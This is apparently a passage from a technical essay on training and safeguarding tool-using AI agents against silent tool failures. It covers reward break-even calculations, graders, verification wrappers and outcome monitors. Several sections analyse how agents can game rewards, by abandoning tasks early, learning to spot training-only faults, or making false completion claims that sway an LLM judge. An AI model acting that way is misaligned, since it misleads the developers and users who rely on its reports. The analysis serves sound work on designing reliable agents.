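At a silent failure rate of 3%, 97 of every 100 checks confirm an email that went out normally. With all the rewards in place, 100 checks lose 1.0 in reward and gain about 3.3, so the agent should still check. At a rate of 0.5%, they would gain only 0.55, which is less than they lose. An agent that practiced with frequent failures may therefore check too much when it moves to a more reliable service. Training can include tools that almost never fail, and tasks where a mistake matters little, so that the agent learns when a check is worthwhile. The ThinkingBox results offer some reassurance. Multiplying the cost per success by the pass rate gives the cost per attempt, which fell by about 8% after training, so the model did not learn to add expensive checks everywhere.

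A check can also cause a duplicate action if the outbox updates slowly. Suppose 2% of checks miss an email that did go out, the agent sends it again each time, and the grader gives zero for the duplicate. The break-even failure rate then rises from 0.9% to about 2.7%. An agent that waits and looks again can avoid many of these duplicates. The environment can also accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request. Agents should practice with and without keys, because many real services don't support them.

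Rewarding honest failure reports can make an agent give up too early. With the rewards above, an agent that can't check its result earns 0.3 by doing nothing and reporting "not sent". If it tries and reports success, it earns 1 if the report is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. Trying therefore earns more on average only if the chance of success is above 53%. The developer can reserve the 0.3 for failures that the environment makes impossible to repair, and give zero to an agent that abandons a solvable task. The threshold then falls to 33%. A reliable check removes most of the remaining incentive to give up early, because an agent that knows it failed can say so and avoid the penalty.

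An agent may also learn to recognize the training failures instead of checking generally. If every lost email has an unusually short ID, the agent can learn to check only when it sees one. If only the email tool ever fails, the agent may learn to check only that tool. Failures should vary across tools, positions in the task and kinds of fault, and the developer should keep at least one kind of fault out of training for a final test.

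*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) shows how far detection rates can drop on unfamiliar faults. Its monitor is a program that learns rules from normal tool results, such as that a price is always positive. It flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in an existing benchmark, but only about 46% of faults that someone had based on real incidents without seeing the rules. In the second set, it caught 83% of faults in structured values and 22% of those in ordinary text. A trained agent may generalize better than a list of rules, but it would need to pass the same kind of test on unfamiliar faults.

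### The grader can also be wrong

A state-based grader can miss errors that its requirements don't cover. For example, an invoice grader that only checks that a row exists will accept a row with the wrong amount. Wang and colleagues also argue that grading code can misjudge an attempt when the environment breaks, and note that τ²-Bench and other well-known benchmarks needed corrections for wrong verdicts. In Agent World Model, a language model therefore makes the final decision based on the agent's transcript and the changes in the database. It can attribute a failure to the agent or to the environment.

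This brings back the risk that a confident report will sway the judge, as Advani found with older models. The database evidence should reduce that risk but may not remove it. With h = 0.3 and f = 0.5, a false completion claim earns more than an honest report if the grader accepts over 53% of such claims. ThinkingBox uses code to check the records and asks a model only narrow questions, such as whether the agent warned the traveler that the quiet room wasn't guaranteed. That works when the developer can specify the correct records in advance. Li and colleagues inspected every benchmark task by hand, which would be harder with 10,000 generated tasks.

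Accidental failures need to be handled separately from planted ones. Microsoft replaced training attempts interrupted by system errors, so that a crashed server didn't count as a wrong answer. Hugging Face's documentation page for running the ThinkingBox benchmark likewise reports infrastructure failures separately from the agent's. A simulated user can introduce errors too. In an audit of 19,390 simulated-user messages from ThinkingBox, two language models flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory information. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rate is probably lower.

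### Wrappers and monitors can check without retraining the agent

Developers can also add safeguards to the software that runs the agent's tools. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that handles unclear replies such as timeouts. The wrapper first checks whether the action took effect. It repeats the call, with an idempotency key attached, only if the check shows that the action didn't take effect.

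In one simulated task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. The researchers ran this task 25 times in each condition.

| Rate of planted faults | Success, without and with the wrapper | Runs with a duplicate action, without and with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92%, 100% | 20%, 0% |
| Medium | 84%, 100% | 44%, 16% |
| High | 64%, 100% | 72%, 20% |

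The comparison probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the agent without the wrapper had instructions to retry failed calls without checking. Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate comparison, about 58% of runs succeeded with blind retries, 72% with a check before each retry and 80% with a check and no retry.

This wrapper wouldn't catch the silent failures in the rebuilt `send_email`, because it accepts any "success" reply without a lookup. A developer could extend the lookup to every successful reply, much as Orzechowski and colleagues had a program confirm every completion report in their storage study, but this would add a read after each important action.

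Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor checks tool results even when they look normal. When a result breaks one of its rules, the monitor adds a notice that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent then decides what to do. On a benchmark with planted silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of tasks without the monitor and 28.1% with it. The models already had instructions to inspect unexpected results, so that general warning had not been enough. The notices added about 7% to the cost in one comparison.

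The list of tools produced the improvement. When the researchers removed the list but kept the warning, the completion rate fell to the level without a monitor. Restoring the list raised the rate by 11.4 percentage points. This fits the break-even formula, in which detecting a failure has little value without a way to repair it.

On 114 runs without faults, the monitor fixed five that would otherwise have failed and caused five to fail that would have succeeded. It didn't improve completion on the unfamiliar faults based on real incidents, although about two-thirds of those runs succeeded without it. The planted faults changed only what the agent read, not the stored records, so the experiments don't test whether the monitor would detect a lost email.

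A safeguard works with any model and takes effect immediately, but somebody has to define what each tool should return or change. The wrapper's designers, for example, wrote a separate test for each action. Training might produce a habit of checking that carries over to tools that have no test, but it can't guarantee that the agent will check every time. For a payment or an important email, a developer has good reason to use both.

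If a wrapper confirms and repairs every email throughout training, the agent has almost no silent failures to find, so it gains nothing by checking, just as it would with a stub. The developer should switch the wrapper off for some training tasks and keep it on when the agent works for real users.
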